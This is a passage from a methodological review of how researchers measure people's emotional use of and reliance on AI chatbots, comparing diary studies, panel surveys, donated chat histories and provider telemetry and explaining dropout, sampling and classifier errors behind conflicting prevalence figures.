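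Most other studies decided for the participants which chatbot they would use, or how often. *Beyond Her* (2026) reports on 102 people who already used role-play companions. They rated their mood with emojis three times a day for 14 days. The participants used their preferred companions, but the study had them do so daily for the first week. Their ratings can show how mood changes during steady use, but not which moods would have led people to use the companion unprompted.

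*MEM-STRESS* (2026) had 60 people talk to a stress-management chatbot in scheduled sessions and rate their feelings before and after. They completed an average of 12.9 of 13 sessions, and 769 of the 772 completed sessions had both ratings. People evidently report very reliably when the researcher schedules the sessions, but the number of sessions then reflects the schedule rather than their need for support. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) studied an emotional-support program for 14 days. Participants had a morning check-in and an evening reflection, and could also log moments in between. Nineteen of the 24 recruits finished.

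In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), lonely adults built their own support chatbots and wrote at least one diary entry a day. Only people facing emotional struggles could take part, so everyone in the sample had a reason to seek support. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, people used two mental health apps, Woebot and Wysa, for two weeks each and recorded moments that felt emotionally significant. They didn't have to write every day, so the entries leave out routine moments. Irregular journaling can also spoil the data, as it did in *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction and its impact on loneliness*.

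Some diary studies don't collect reports soon after the events. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) includes a "retrospective diary study" in which people with AI partners answered 13 prompts by sharing screenshots of key moments from their chat histories. The researchers deliberately avoided daily entries because a key moment could have come at any time in the relationship. This is a sensible way to study how a romance develops, and the screenshots are better evidence than memory, but the participants still relied on memory to choose which moments were key.

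### Larger studies that ask less often

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the largest study with daily reports. They recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes and fill in a questionnaire every day. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. For the last two, they used scales similar to those Milton and colleagues later used.

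The 981 people who finished the study held 31,857 conversations, about 32 each. Besides the signs of dependence among the heaviest users mentioned earlier, Phang and colleagues report that talking by voice was associated with better well-being among people who spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, and that people who were lonely at the start tended to do worse.

The link between heavy use and dependence comes from comparing people with one another. The researchers assigned each person's topic and mode at random, but participants decided how far to go beyond five minutes, so those already inclined to become dependent may have talked for longer. The trial also can't show how common emotional use is, because its instructions largely determined how much of it occurred. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which analyses a 28-day trial of the same design, found that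 more than 40% of conversations in the personal-topic group were for emotional support, far more than in the other two groups.

In July and August 2024, Microsoft's *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) had 89 people use one of four chatbots for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 carried on as usual. All 149 answered a survey at the start and each week after that, six in total, about their attachment to AI, their dependence on it and their liking for other people's company.

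Attachment rose by 33 percentage points among the active users. This figure comes from average ratings of the statement "I feel attached to" the chatbot, so it doesn't mean that a third of them became attached. The rise is also less surprising because one of the five suggested activities was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. The researchers had also favoured lonely people and people who rarely used AI when choosing participants. The result shows that attachment can grow within weeks when such people try to form it, but it is weak evidence about users who aren't encouraged to try.

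In the deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues paid 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from any device. Participants answered five longer surveys and 11 short daily ones about their mood, how many people they had dealt with, and how long they had socialised and worked.

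Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer were still slightly less lonely than the others, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The daily reports showed that the gap in social contact widened steadily over the fortnight while working time stayed about the same, a pattern that before-and-after surveys couldn't show. The loneliness effect during the experiment was only about a third of the 0.3 standard deviations the team designed the study to detect, so its true size remains uncertain.

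Mood didn't change significantly, which is the result most relevant to emotional dependence. If many participants had been emotionally dependent, two weeks without AI should have made the group feel worse. But the researchers admitted only people who would stop using AI for $40 a week, and a person who can't bear to lose access would probably refuse. The experiment therefore shows how ordinary heavy users cope without AI, but very little about dependent ones.

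Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed natural use for the longest time. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, each survey asked how often people had used chatbots over the past four months for social purposes, such as advice on life decisions, regular conversation or companionship. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had.

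People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more at the next, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated four months later. The second link appeared only with a single question about emotional isolation, and chatbot use didn't predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* makes the stronger claim that even small increases in use made a difference to loneliness.

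Surveying the same people four times can also show whether the 26% to 30% who used chatbots socially were the same people each time, which separate surveys can't. If they were, about 28% used chatbots socially during the year, but if each person's use in one survey were unrelated to their use in the others, the share who did so at least once would be 73%. The published summaries give only the 26% to 30% range, although the data could show the actual share for the year.

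### Who leaves, who tires and who changes

All these studies lost participants, and two of them lost more than half.

| Study | Reports requested | Began | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT trial | Daily questionnaires for 28 days | 2,539 recruited | 981 (39%) |
| Chandra and colleagues | Six surveys in five weeks | About 199 | 149 (75%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 11 daily and five longer surveys | 625 | 500 (80%) |
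| Folk and Dunn | Four surveys in 12 months | 2,149 answered at least one | 979 answered all (46%) |

Dropout biases the results if the people who leave differ from those who stay, and there is good reason to suspect this with emotional reliance. People in a crisis have less energy for questionnaires, and people who spend hours a night with a companion chatbot may not want to look closely at the habit. Suppose 10% of those who join a study are emotionally dependent, and that 30% of them finish, compared with 40% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 30 dependent and 360 other participants would finish, so the dependent share would appear to fall from 10% to 7.7% although nobody had changed.

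Dropout can also differ between groups. In the deactivation experiment, 85.9% of those asked to give up AI for two weeks finished, compared with 74.3% of those asked to give it up for a day. The two-week group may have stayed because they could earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn $5.71. The experiment understated the benefit of stopping if the loneliest members of the one-day group left, and overstated it if the least lonely left. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the remaining participants to resemble the original groups and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they had measured.

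*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots altogether. Nobody knows whether the other 743 had also quit and lost interest in the survey, or had become too absorbed in chatbots to answer it. The study used a Heckman correction, which first models who returns and then adjusts the results for the estimated chance of returning. This works best with a measured factor that affects whether people return but not how they feel, and such a factor is hard to find.

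Fatigue makes the data worse even among people who finish. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Parental Well-Being and Time Use*, parents answered between 12 and 27 questions at each prompt, with more questions for those who reported more activities. Participants in such a study soon learn that reporting more means a longer form, so if a chatbot diary adds ten questions after every "yes", people will learn to answer "no".

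A high completion rate can also hide the loss of the reports that matter most. *Completion Rates of Smart Technology Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a meta-analysis, points out that "compliance" implies a choice to answer, but Leila may feel unable to write anything on a terrible day. If she skips three of her six worst days, she still returns 25 of 28 reports (89%), but her diary shows six supportive conversations instead of 12. To limit this problem, researchers can let her answer the one essential question from a missed day the next morning. They can also check whether a low mood one evening predicts a missing report the next evening.

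Keeping a diary may also change the behaviour it records. In *The perceived utility and scope of ecological momentary assessment and interventions*, people in treatment for self-injury said that prompts taught them to pause and notice patterns in their feelings. This is useful in therapy, but it could distort a study of reliance, because someone who notices that she keeps confiding in a chatbot may decide to ring a friend instead.

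The deactivation experiment offers weak evidence of this. Two weeks after it ended, both groups reported less problematic AI use than before, including the people who had given up AI for only one day. Taking part may have made them more careful, or their use may have been unusually high when they joined and then returned to normal.

Being studied may change how people use a chatbot, and researchers reduce this effect by asking fewer questions or observing less obviously. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which followed 183 people for 21 days, the researchers requested chat logs only at the end, in case people who knew they were being observed behaved differently. Chandra and colleagues, however, repeatedly reminded participants that staff could read their conversations, for good ethical reasons. People who kept that warning in mind probably confided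 less.

A comparison group that only keeps a diary doesn't always solve the problem. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* compared 296 first-year students who talked to a chatbot, talked to another student or wrote in a journal every day for two weeks. The journal group wrote one sentence a day, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. If writing that sentence eased loneliness a little, comparing the chatbot with the journal would hide part of the chatbot's benefit. A better test of the diary's own effect is to randomly assign people to report either daily or once at the end, and compare how much the two groups used the chatbot.

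### Why a diary gives a poor percentage

A diary study can collect thousands of reports from few people, which makes the sample look larger than it is. Suppose 100 randomly chosen adults report daily for 28 days, and 10 of them use a chatbot for emotional support at some point. The study has 2,800 reports, but it estimates the share of people who use chatbots this way from only 100 people. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or about 6 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. Another month of reports from the same people would not narrow that margin.

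Extra days help more if the aim is to estimate the share of days on which people seek support. How much they help depends on how alike one person's days are, as measured by the intraclass correlation. This is 0 if a person's days are no more alike than those of different people and 1 if they are all the same. With *m* days per person and a correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent reports is the total number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The table applies this formula to 2,800 reports, assuming people seek support on 10% of days.

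| Correlation between one person's days | Equivalent number of independent reports | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,800 | 1.1 points |
| 0.3 | 308 | 3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 193 | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 100 | 5.9 points |

Emotional use is a habit for some people and unknown to others, so the correlation is unlikely to be near zero.

Cutting the margin of error for the share of people to 2 percentage points would require about 860 people to complete the diary. At the OpenAI and MIT trial's completion rate, that means recruiting more than 2,200, and dropout could still bias the figure. The same number of people could be asked one survey question for a fraction of the cost.

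A general sample also wastes most of the diary's detail. If 10 of the 100 participants use chatbots emotionally, the other 90 spend a month reporting no emotional use, and every finding about when and why people seek support depends on those 10. Volpato and colleagues avoided this by recruiting only regular emotional users, but such a sample can't show how common these users are in the population.

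Researchers can use diaries to estimate how common a pattern of chatbot use is if they draw the participants from a large random survey. If the survey finds that 10% of adults use chatbots emotionally, and 15% of 200 such users who keep a diary turn to the chatbot only on their worst days, then about 1.5% of adults follow that pattern. The margin of error from the diary sample gives a range of 1.0% to 2.0%, which doesn't account for the survey's own error or for emotional users who decline to keep a diary.

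## Joining what people say to what they typed

A survey or diary records what people say about their chatbot use, and a log records what they typed. A researcher who has both for the same person can find out whether a man who says he never confides in ChatGPT has done so, or whether a woman whose chats read like a romance thinks of them as a game.

### Two ways to make the link

In data donation, participants export their chat history and consent to share it with researchers. They also answer a survey, and the researchers match the answers to the chat history using a random code attached to both. A chatbot provider can instead survey its users and match their replies to its own logs by account identifier.

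Before participants consent to donate their chats, they need to know who will read them and whether a paper might quote them, because chats can be very private. The donated Character.AI chats described below include accounts of sexual assault and suicidal thoughts. Chats also contain details about relatives and partners who never agreed to take part.

Participants then export their chat history. Those in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) requested theirs under the European Union's data protection law. The files could include a name, phone number and email address as well as the conversations. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues wrote a browser extension that saved the chats to a file.

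The extension let participants review the file and remove sensitive passages on their own computers before uploading it to a university server that only the research team could open. Removing passages protects donors, but people are most likely to remove what embarrasses them, which may be the emotional content the study is about. A tool could count the removed messages without keeping their text, so researchers would at least know how much was missing.

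Finally, software labels the conversations. Nguyen and colleagues, whose scheme of reliance behaviours was described earlier, ran open models on their own machines so that no AI company received the text. Zhang and colleagues used a local model to summarise each session, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the summaries.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, collected only labels, dates and totals from participants' chat histories. Their website sent each history to Google's Gemini model for labelling without storing it. The participant then downloaded a file of the results and could inspect it before deciding whether to hand it over. Because the researchers never held the conversations, they couldn't check the labels against participants' own words.

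Privacy protection can also make linking impossible. The 36 undergraduates in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) donated their full account histories, but the researchers kept no record of which student had supplied which file, so nobody could later check whether lonelier students had more emotional chats.

When the provider matches survey answers to chat logs, users don't have to export their chats and can't pick which ones to share. The provider also has logs for people who ignored the survey, so unlike outside researchers, it can measure how they differ from those who answered.

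### Three figures for companionship on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 were eligible and 1,131 completed the survey, and 237 of those donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. An earlier version of the study counted 244 donors, the number still given in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*.

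The study produced three very different figures for companionship.

| Evidence | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, one answer allowed | Companionship is the main reason for use | 11.8% of 1,131 people |
| Survey, own words | The description of the relationship includes a term such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" | 51.0% of 1,131 people |
| Donated chats | At least one companion-like session | 92.9% of 237 donors |

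Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship is more common in practice than people's explicit answers suggest. The three figures could all be right, though, even if everyone answered honestly. Someone who mostly plays adventure games with the bots and occasionally tells one about a bad day would give entertainment as her main reason, might call the bot a friend, and would have at least one companion-like session.

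The wording of the questions also widened the gap between the two survey figures. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, gives that wording. The entertainment option was "using chatbots for fun or to pass the time". The companionship option described seeing chatbots as a human-like means of interaction with social value, which few people would say of themselves. The open question asked for a few keywords and gave four examples, "friend, system, partner, tool", two of which counted as companionship.

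The 92.9% figure depends heavily on the "at least one" threshold. Donors gave about 20 sessions each. If one session in eight were companion-like and these were spread evenly among donors, 93% of donors would have at least one. Labelling errors add up in the same way. A false alarm rate of 2% per session would flag a third of donors who had no such sessions.

Zhang and colleagues also define companionship use broadly, as emotional, interpersonal or affective engagement, which can include a love scene between two fictional characters. They acknowledge that some of what they counted was storytelling. One summary they use in their supplement to illustrate "emotional and social support" describes a user asking a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds much more like a fantasy plot than a real request for help.

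Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of 155 donated Replika and Character.AI transcripts because these consisted entirely of role-play. In the remaining conversations, 14.0% included a request for comfort or support, whereas Zhang and colleagues found support-seeking in 80.3% of sessions. Role-play can't explain the whole gap, because the two teams used different definitions and their donors differed, but labeling fictional distress as support-seeking would produce a gap in this direction.

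Another figure in the study doesn't fit the 92.9% total. Among people who did not name companionship as their main use, 47.8% reportedly had at least one companion-like conversation. If so, at least 86% of donors would need to have named companionship to produce that total. Only 11.8% of all respondents did, and they were no more likely than others to donate. The 47.8% probably has a different denominator, so it isn't safe to quote as a share of donors.

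Some under-reporting is still likely. Of the people who gave another main reason, 46.8% used companionship terms for their chatbot, and the leading examples probably don't explain all of that. But the difference between 11.8% and 92.9% doesn't measure under-reporting, because most of it could come from the change of question and the breadth of the label.

The link between using chatbots for companionship and reporting lower well-being depended less on the choice of measure. It appeared whether the researchers used the main reason, the keywords or the chats. The study can't show which caused which, but the agreement between measures makes it less likely that one badly worded question produced the link.

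### Comparing ChatGPT users' answers with their messages

*Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, University of Washington, 2026) examines whether people who are anxious about close relationships use ChatGPT differently. The researchers recruited 510 people aged 18 to 25 who had used it at least ten times in two weeks. They analyzed survey responses from the 168 who completed both parts, and 105 usable chat histories containing 19,930 short messages.

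About 39% of the 168 participants agreed that they found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people. The researchers also read 200 messages, half from people with high relationship anxiety and half from people who avoid closeness. They classed 59% of the anxious group's messages and 77% of the avoidant group's as homework or technical help, and 13% and 7% as self-expression. Some of the self-expression was painful, such as "Can you please love me?", but the avoidant group's examples include requests for cartoon pictures.

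These results are compatible because the 39% is a share of people and the others are shares of messages. The researchers also read only ten messages per person. If 5% of someone's messages were emotional, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the ten were.

The two kinds of data point in the same direction. More anxious people reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.40) and used more emotional words in their messages (0.31). For the word counts, the team kept only messages under 20 words, to exclude pasted homework. This also excluded any long account of a break-up, so the second correlation is based on the messages where people had the least room to confide.

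OpenAI matched a survey to its own logs in November 2024. Phang and colleagues showed an 11-question pop-up to both the heavy and the randomly chosen voice users in their log study. They received 4,076 replies, each linked to an account. Only about 400 people qualified for the match, which required a completed survey and more than 80% of conversations in English.

People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad labels, such as loneliness and dependence, in a larger share of their conversations. They also more often expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to the chatbot. This is useful evidence that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves, but it shows only that the two measures tend to rise together. If the classifiers flagged twice as many conversations as they should for everyone, people who considered ChatGPT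 a friend would still score higher.

The match also missed some people and some conversations. The pop-up appeared only on the website, but the voice feature was at first available only on phones, so voice users who never used the website couldn't answer. The labels covered only voice conversations, so someone who asked for recipes aloud but typed about her divorce would have looked unemotional.

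### How well people know their own use

Researchers had compared self-reports with logs for years before chatbots became popular. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 comparisons from 44 studies, mostly of phone use. The average correlation between what people reported and what their devices recorded was 0.38, so people's answers accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

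In 49 comparisons of group averages, the reported figure came within 5% of the logged one only three times. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct survey answers by raising or lowering them all by a standard amount.

Even random error can hide a real link. Suppose logged emotional use correlates with loneliness at 0.30, and survey answers correlate with logged use at 0.38 because of random mistakes. The survey would then show a correlation with loneliness of only 0.30 × 0.38, or about 0.11. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 85 people, while detecting 0.11 takes about 600. Accurate logs from a hundred people can therefore detect the link more reliably than survey answers from several hundred.

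The errors may not be random, though. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which how inaccurately people reported their use was related to their well-being. If lonely people overestimate their chatbot use, a survey will show a link between loneliness and use even if none exists.

Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even less with logs, at 0.25 on average. This low correlation is weaker evidence of error, because the questionnaires measure something other than time.

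Newer studies have directly tested how well people know their own chatbot use. Cheng and colleagues studied requests on personal matters, which overlap with the advice part of emotional use. They distinguished people who ask the chatbot to judge or decide for them from people who ask for help thinking something through. Their 52 donors, who supplied labels for 140,834 messages, had first ranked eight such roles by how often they used AI in each.

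Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent role, when random guessing would give six or seven. As a group, the donors ranked asking the AI to make a decision third, but it was the most common role in their data. They ranked asking it to lay out different perspectives second, but it was the second least common. When a role that involved asking the AI to decide was among a donor's three most common, the donor had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles.

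Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, since the classifier agreed with each of two human experts on only about 73% of messages. Donors may also have understood the roles differently. After seeing their results, 92% agreed that the report reflected their use accurately, but people can easily accept a plausible report illustrated with their own messages. Still, the errors were mostly flattering, which random mislabelling would not produce.

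Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied a different behaviour, the use of AI to help complete paid studies on Prolific, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. When asked directly, 11.3% of workers said they had done this at some point. Among 408 weekly ChatGPT users who donated their histories, 68.4% had done so.

The two groups were different people, and 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. But at most 18% of those weekly users admitted it. Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, because a list experiment, the indirect method described earlier, gave 14.2%. Forgetting is a better explanation. The help appeared in only 1% of the donors' submissions, so many workers had to remember a few occasions spread over several years.

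The 68.4% may also be too high, since each donor had made about 1,750 submissions. If the classifier had examined all of them and wrongly flagged one in 2,000, about 58% of donors would be flagged at least once even if none had used AI for their submissions. The share would be lower in practice because the classifier examined only submissions made while the donor was also using ChatGPT. However, the researchers checked its labels on only 100 submissions, too few to rule out such an error rate.

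A log from one service can also make an honest person look like an over-reporter. In the same study, 76.5% of donors used another AI service more than once a month, and a ChatGPT history does not include that use.

The fairest test would be to ask people how many conversations they had for comfort, advice or company on one named service in the past seven days, then count such conversations in the service's log for the same seven days. None of the studies here did this, so there is still no good estimate of how much people under-report or over-report emotional use.

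### Who drops out before the match

Each study lost many people between the survey and the usable histories.

| Study | Starting group | Usable match | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 surveyed | 237 | 21% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 303 surveyed | 130, or 110 after removing role-play | 43%, or 36% |
| Wang and colleagues | 168 surveyed | 105 | 63% |
| Phang and colleagues | 4,076 replies | About 400 | 10% |
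| Cheng and colleagues | 139 eligible | 52 | 37% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 767 earlier donors | 408 | 53% |

These percentages reflect more than refusals. Of the 303 people in Nguyen and colleagues' sample, 136 didn't consent to donate, and another 37 sent only screenshots. Wang and colleagues discarded histories shorter than ten pages, which removed light users. OpenAI's losses came mainly from its language rule and the limits of its analysis.

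Willingness to donate data also doesn't reliably predict who will finish. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only a third of those, or about 27% of the total, did so. People who trusted researchers were more likely to finish.

Donating takes some technical confidence as well as trust. Zhang and colleagues' participants had to install a browser extension and upload a file to earn an extra $20.

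Zhang and colleagues admitted only people who had talked to at least three different chatbots. That rule would have excluded someone devoted to a single companion, who is perhaps the clearest candidate for emotional dependence.

Zhang and colleagues could compare donors with non-donors because both groups answered the survey. Donors had used the site for longer, were more often single, reported lower well-being and were more willing to tell chatbots personal things. These differences suggest that the 92.9% is too high for the full group. But donors also chose which conversations to share, and any who held back intimate ones would have lowered the figure.

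The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its table shows that intensive users were less likely to donate once other characteristics were taken into account. It is therefore unclear whether the donated chats over-represent or under-represent the people who use the bots most, which matters for measuring emotional reliance.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted their analysis of well-being with a Heckman correction, the method described earlier for people who don't return to a follow-up survey. Their model of who donates included age, gender, relationship status and time on the site. It left out readiness to confide, intensity of use and well-being, which all predicted donation. The correction applies to the link between companionship and well-being, not to the 92.9%.

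As with forum posts, weighting the donors to resemble everyone surveyed would correct only for the traits that the survey measured.

About 220 of the 237 donors had a companion-like session. Based on the donations alone, the share among all 1,131 people could be anywhere from 19.5%, if none of the 894 non-donors had one, to 98.5%, if all of them did. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the non-donors.

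Sehgal and colleagues found some reassurance on this point. Of 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories for an earlier study, 425 later agreed to share their Prolific records too, and those who declined had similar daily ChatGPT use to those who agreed. But everyone in that comparison had already donated their chats, so it leaves out people who refuse to share them at all.

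## Reconciling conflicting figures and choosing a method

In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (2026), Bodner, Lim and colleagues report that estimates of the share of AI users who turn to AI for mental health support range from 3% to 70%. After reviewing surveys carried out since the start of 2024, they put the share at about 27%.

### Where the spread comes from

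The two ends of that range measure different things. The 3% is Anthropic's figure of 2.9% of conversations, rounded up. For the 70%, the review cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media. But the review's own table lists only 12% of those teenagers as using AI for emotional or mental health support. The 70% is probably the share who had tried an AI companion for any reason.

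The 27% has a similar problem, because Bodner and colleagues describe it as a share of AI users, but some of the surveys they averaged included people who don't use AI. One is a poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 16% of all adults had turned to AI for their mental health in the past year, according to WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings*. Another of the averaged figures, 36%, is the share of parents who said their child used AI for emotional support or companionship. For the largest survey, which supplied more than a third of all the respondents, the review uses the 23% found among millennials, although the figure for baby boomers was 8%.

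How pollsters found their respondents matters at least as much. Two American polls taken within days of each other in December 2025 gave 53.6% and 15%. Random error could explain about five points of that gap. The review's average was 19% for the five surveys that verified respondents' identities and 35.8% for the other 14.

Two of the five verified surveys were small or narrow, and they gave 47% and 5%. The other three were national and gave 12%, 15% and 16%. The two probability-panel surveys described earlier gave 10% for American adults (Pew) and 13.1% for people aged 12 to 21 (McBain and colleagues). The national and probability-panel surveys asked different questions of different age groups, but their results all fall between 10% and 16% of everyone asked. If 27% of chatbot users is right, and 49% of adults use chatbots, the share of all adults is about 13%, which is in the same range.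 Some of that agreement must be luck, because the 27% combines many kinds of percentage.

Different definitions explain part of the remaining gap. KFF began interviewing the day after Pew finished, in February 2026, and found that 16% had used AI for mental health in the past year, while Pew found that 10% had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The share who did something in the past year can't exceed the share who have ever done it, so the two polls must have counted different behaviour or reached different people. KFF asked about "AI tools" as well as chatbots, and about mental health, which could include looking up the side effects of an antidepressant. Pew asked its question only of people who had already said they use a chatbot. Someone who reads the AI summaries above search results, as 60% of adults in Pew's survey do, might have answered yes to KFF without ever being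 asked Pew's question.

Listing such figures side by side makes them seem to disagree more than they do. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) gives 24%, 28%, 29%, 37%, 49% and 54% within three paragraphs. The 49% comes from people with existing mental health problems and the 54% from consumers in ten countries. Refoua and colleagues do warn that the methods and definitions vary.

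### From conversations to people

The largest source of confusion is treating a share of conversations as a share of people. *People use AI for companionship much less than we’re led to think* (Iyer, 2025) reported Anthropic's finding that people turned to Claude for emotional support and personal advice "only 2.9% of the time". That is accurate, but the figure is a share of conversations, while the headline is about people. The number of people who use Claude this way depends on how those conversations are distributed among users.

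Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 2.9% of the 20,000 conversations, or 580, are emotional. If every conversation has the same 2.9% chance of being emotional for every user, about 44% of users (1 − 0.971²⁰) have at least one emotional conversation. If a tenth of the users have all 580, only 10% of users have any, with an average of about six each.

The group could be as small as 29 people who have only emotional conversations with the chatbot, or as large as 580 people who have one emotional conversation each. Multiplying by Pew's 49% converts these figures into the shares of American adults in the table.

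| Who has the emotional conversations | Share of chatbot users in a month | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 29 people who have no other kind | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| A tenth of users | 10% | 4.9% |
| Everyone, at the same rate | 44% | 22% |
| 580 people with one each | 58% | 28% |

A log figure of 2.9% could therefore correspond to anything from about one in 70 adults to more than one in four. It doesn't conflict with Pew's survey, in which 20% of chatbot users had ever sought emotional support or advice.

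The calculation makes five assumptions:

- **Everyone has 20 conversations a month.** Pew's respondents used chatbots very unequally. Of the users, 8% said they were on one almost constantly and another 25% used one more than once a day. A further 16% did so daily, 20% on several days a week and 31% more rarely. If those five answers mean 300, 90, 30, 13 and 2 conversations a month, the average is 55. At a uniform 2.9% rate, 49% of users would have an emotional conversation, compared with 80% if everyone had 55. Unequal use lowers the share of people because the heaviest users would have had one anyway.
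- **The classifier is right.** If its specificity is 98% and its sensitivity 85%, the correction given earlier cuts the 2.9% to 1.1%, and the 44% becomes 20%.
- **Claude's rate applies to every chatbot.** It is probably too low for companion apps.
- **Everyone who "ever" uses a chatbot uses one every month.** Some of Pew's least frequent users won't, which makes the shares of adults slightly too high.
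- **Each person uses one chatbot.** Someone who confides in a second service counts as unemotional on the first.

A provider could remove most of the uncertainty by also reporting how many accounts had at least one emotional conversation in the month. A table of accounts with none, one, two to five, and more than five such conversations would be better still, and would reveal nothing about any individual.

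To study personal guidance conversations, in which people ask what they should do, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from unique users. About 6% of these involved guidance, according to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026).

Because the sample has only one conversation per user, the 6% figure means that at least 6% of the sampled users have asked for guidance at least once, provided the false alarms didn't outnumber the misses. Guidance covers more than emotional use, though. Only 12.3% of the guidance conversations were about relationships and 6.3% about personal development, so the minimum for these more personal topics is about 1% of the sampled users.

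Drawing two conversations at random from each user would show how concentrated emotional conversations are among users. If everyone has the same 2.9% rate, both conversations will be emotional for about 0.08% of users. If a tenth of users have all the emotional conversations, their rate is 29%, and both will be emotional for about 0.8% of all users. A tenfold difference would be easy to detect in a sample of 639,000, as long as the provider also measured the false alarm rate.

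### Five methods side by side

The table shows what each method covers and how it tends to go wrong. The error column applies to estimates of the share of chatbot users, or of adults, who use chatbots emotionally.

| Method | Whom it covers | What it counts | Likely direction of error | Privacy cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | People who choose to post | Posts, or mentions within posts | Usually far too high; can be too low for harm in a supportive forum | Moderate: the posts are public, but the writers didn't agree to be studied | Anyone who can collect the posts |
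| Telemetry | Accounts on one service | Conversations, messages or accounts | Too low if conversations stand in for people; false alarms push it up | High if staff read chats, much lower if software releases only totals | The provider, or outsiders it admits |
| Surveys | A sample of everyone, including non-users | People who say they did it | Too high in opt-in panels when the behaviour is rare; shame and forgetting push it down | Low | Anyone who can pay for a panel |
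| Diaries | Volunteers who will report for weeks | Days, moods and episodes | Too low for dependence if the worst-affected people drop out or skip bad days | Moderate | A research team with funds for a few hundred people |
| Donated chats | Users willing and able to export their history | Conversations tied to a known person | Uncertain: "at least one" pushes it up, withheld chats push it down | High, also for relatives and friends who appear in the chats | A team with secure storage and ethical approval |

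The "what it counts" column matters most for forum data. *The ChatGPT Effect*, a study of social media posts about AI and mental health, reports overreliance at 11.6%. That is 11.6% of 199 mentions of a challenge, or about 23 mentions. A reader who saw only the percentage could easily mistake it for a share of users.

The last column has changed recently for telemetry. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which two university laboratories, at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions and ran a privacy-preserving analysis of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic kept the right to review the results for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that could help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say.

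The outside teams still depended on Anthropic for access. Its lawyers and privacy staff approved the final settings of each analysis, and the samples left out business customers and apps built on Claude. But an outside group could use such an arrangement to ask for the distribution of emotional conversations per account, which no provider has published.

### Which method for which question

A probability survey is the best single method for estimating how many people use chatbots emotionally, because it covers all services and includes people who use none. The questions should name separate behaviours, such as seeking comfort after a bad day, and a fixed period, such as the past 30 days. To check the result, the survey could also ask about one service by name, and that service's provider could count the accounts that had an emotional conversation in the same 30 days. The two figures won't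 match exactly, since some people have several accounts, but a survey figure three times the provider's would need explaining.

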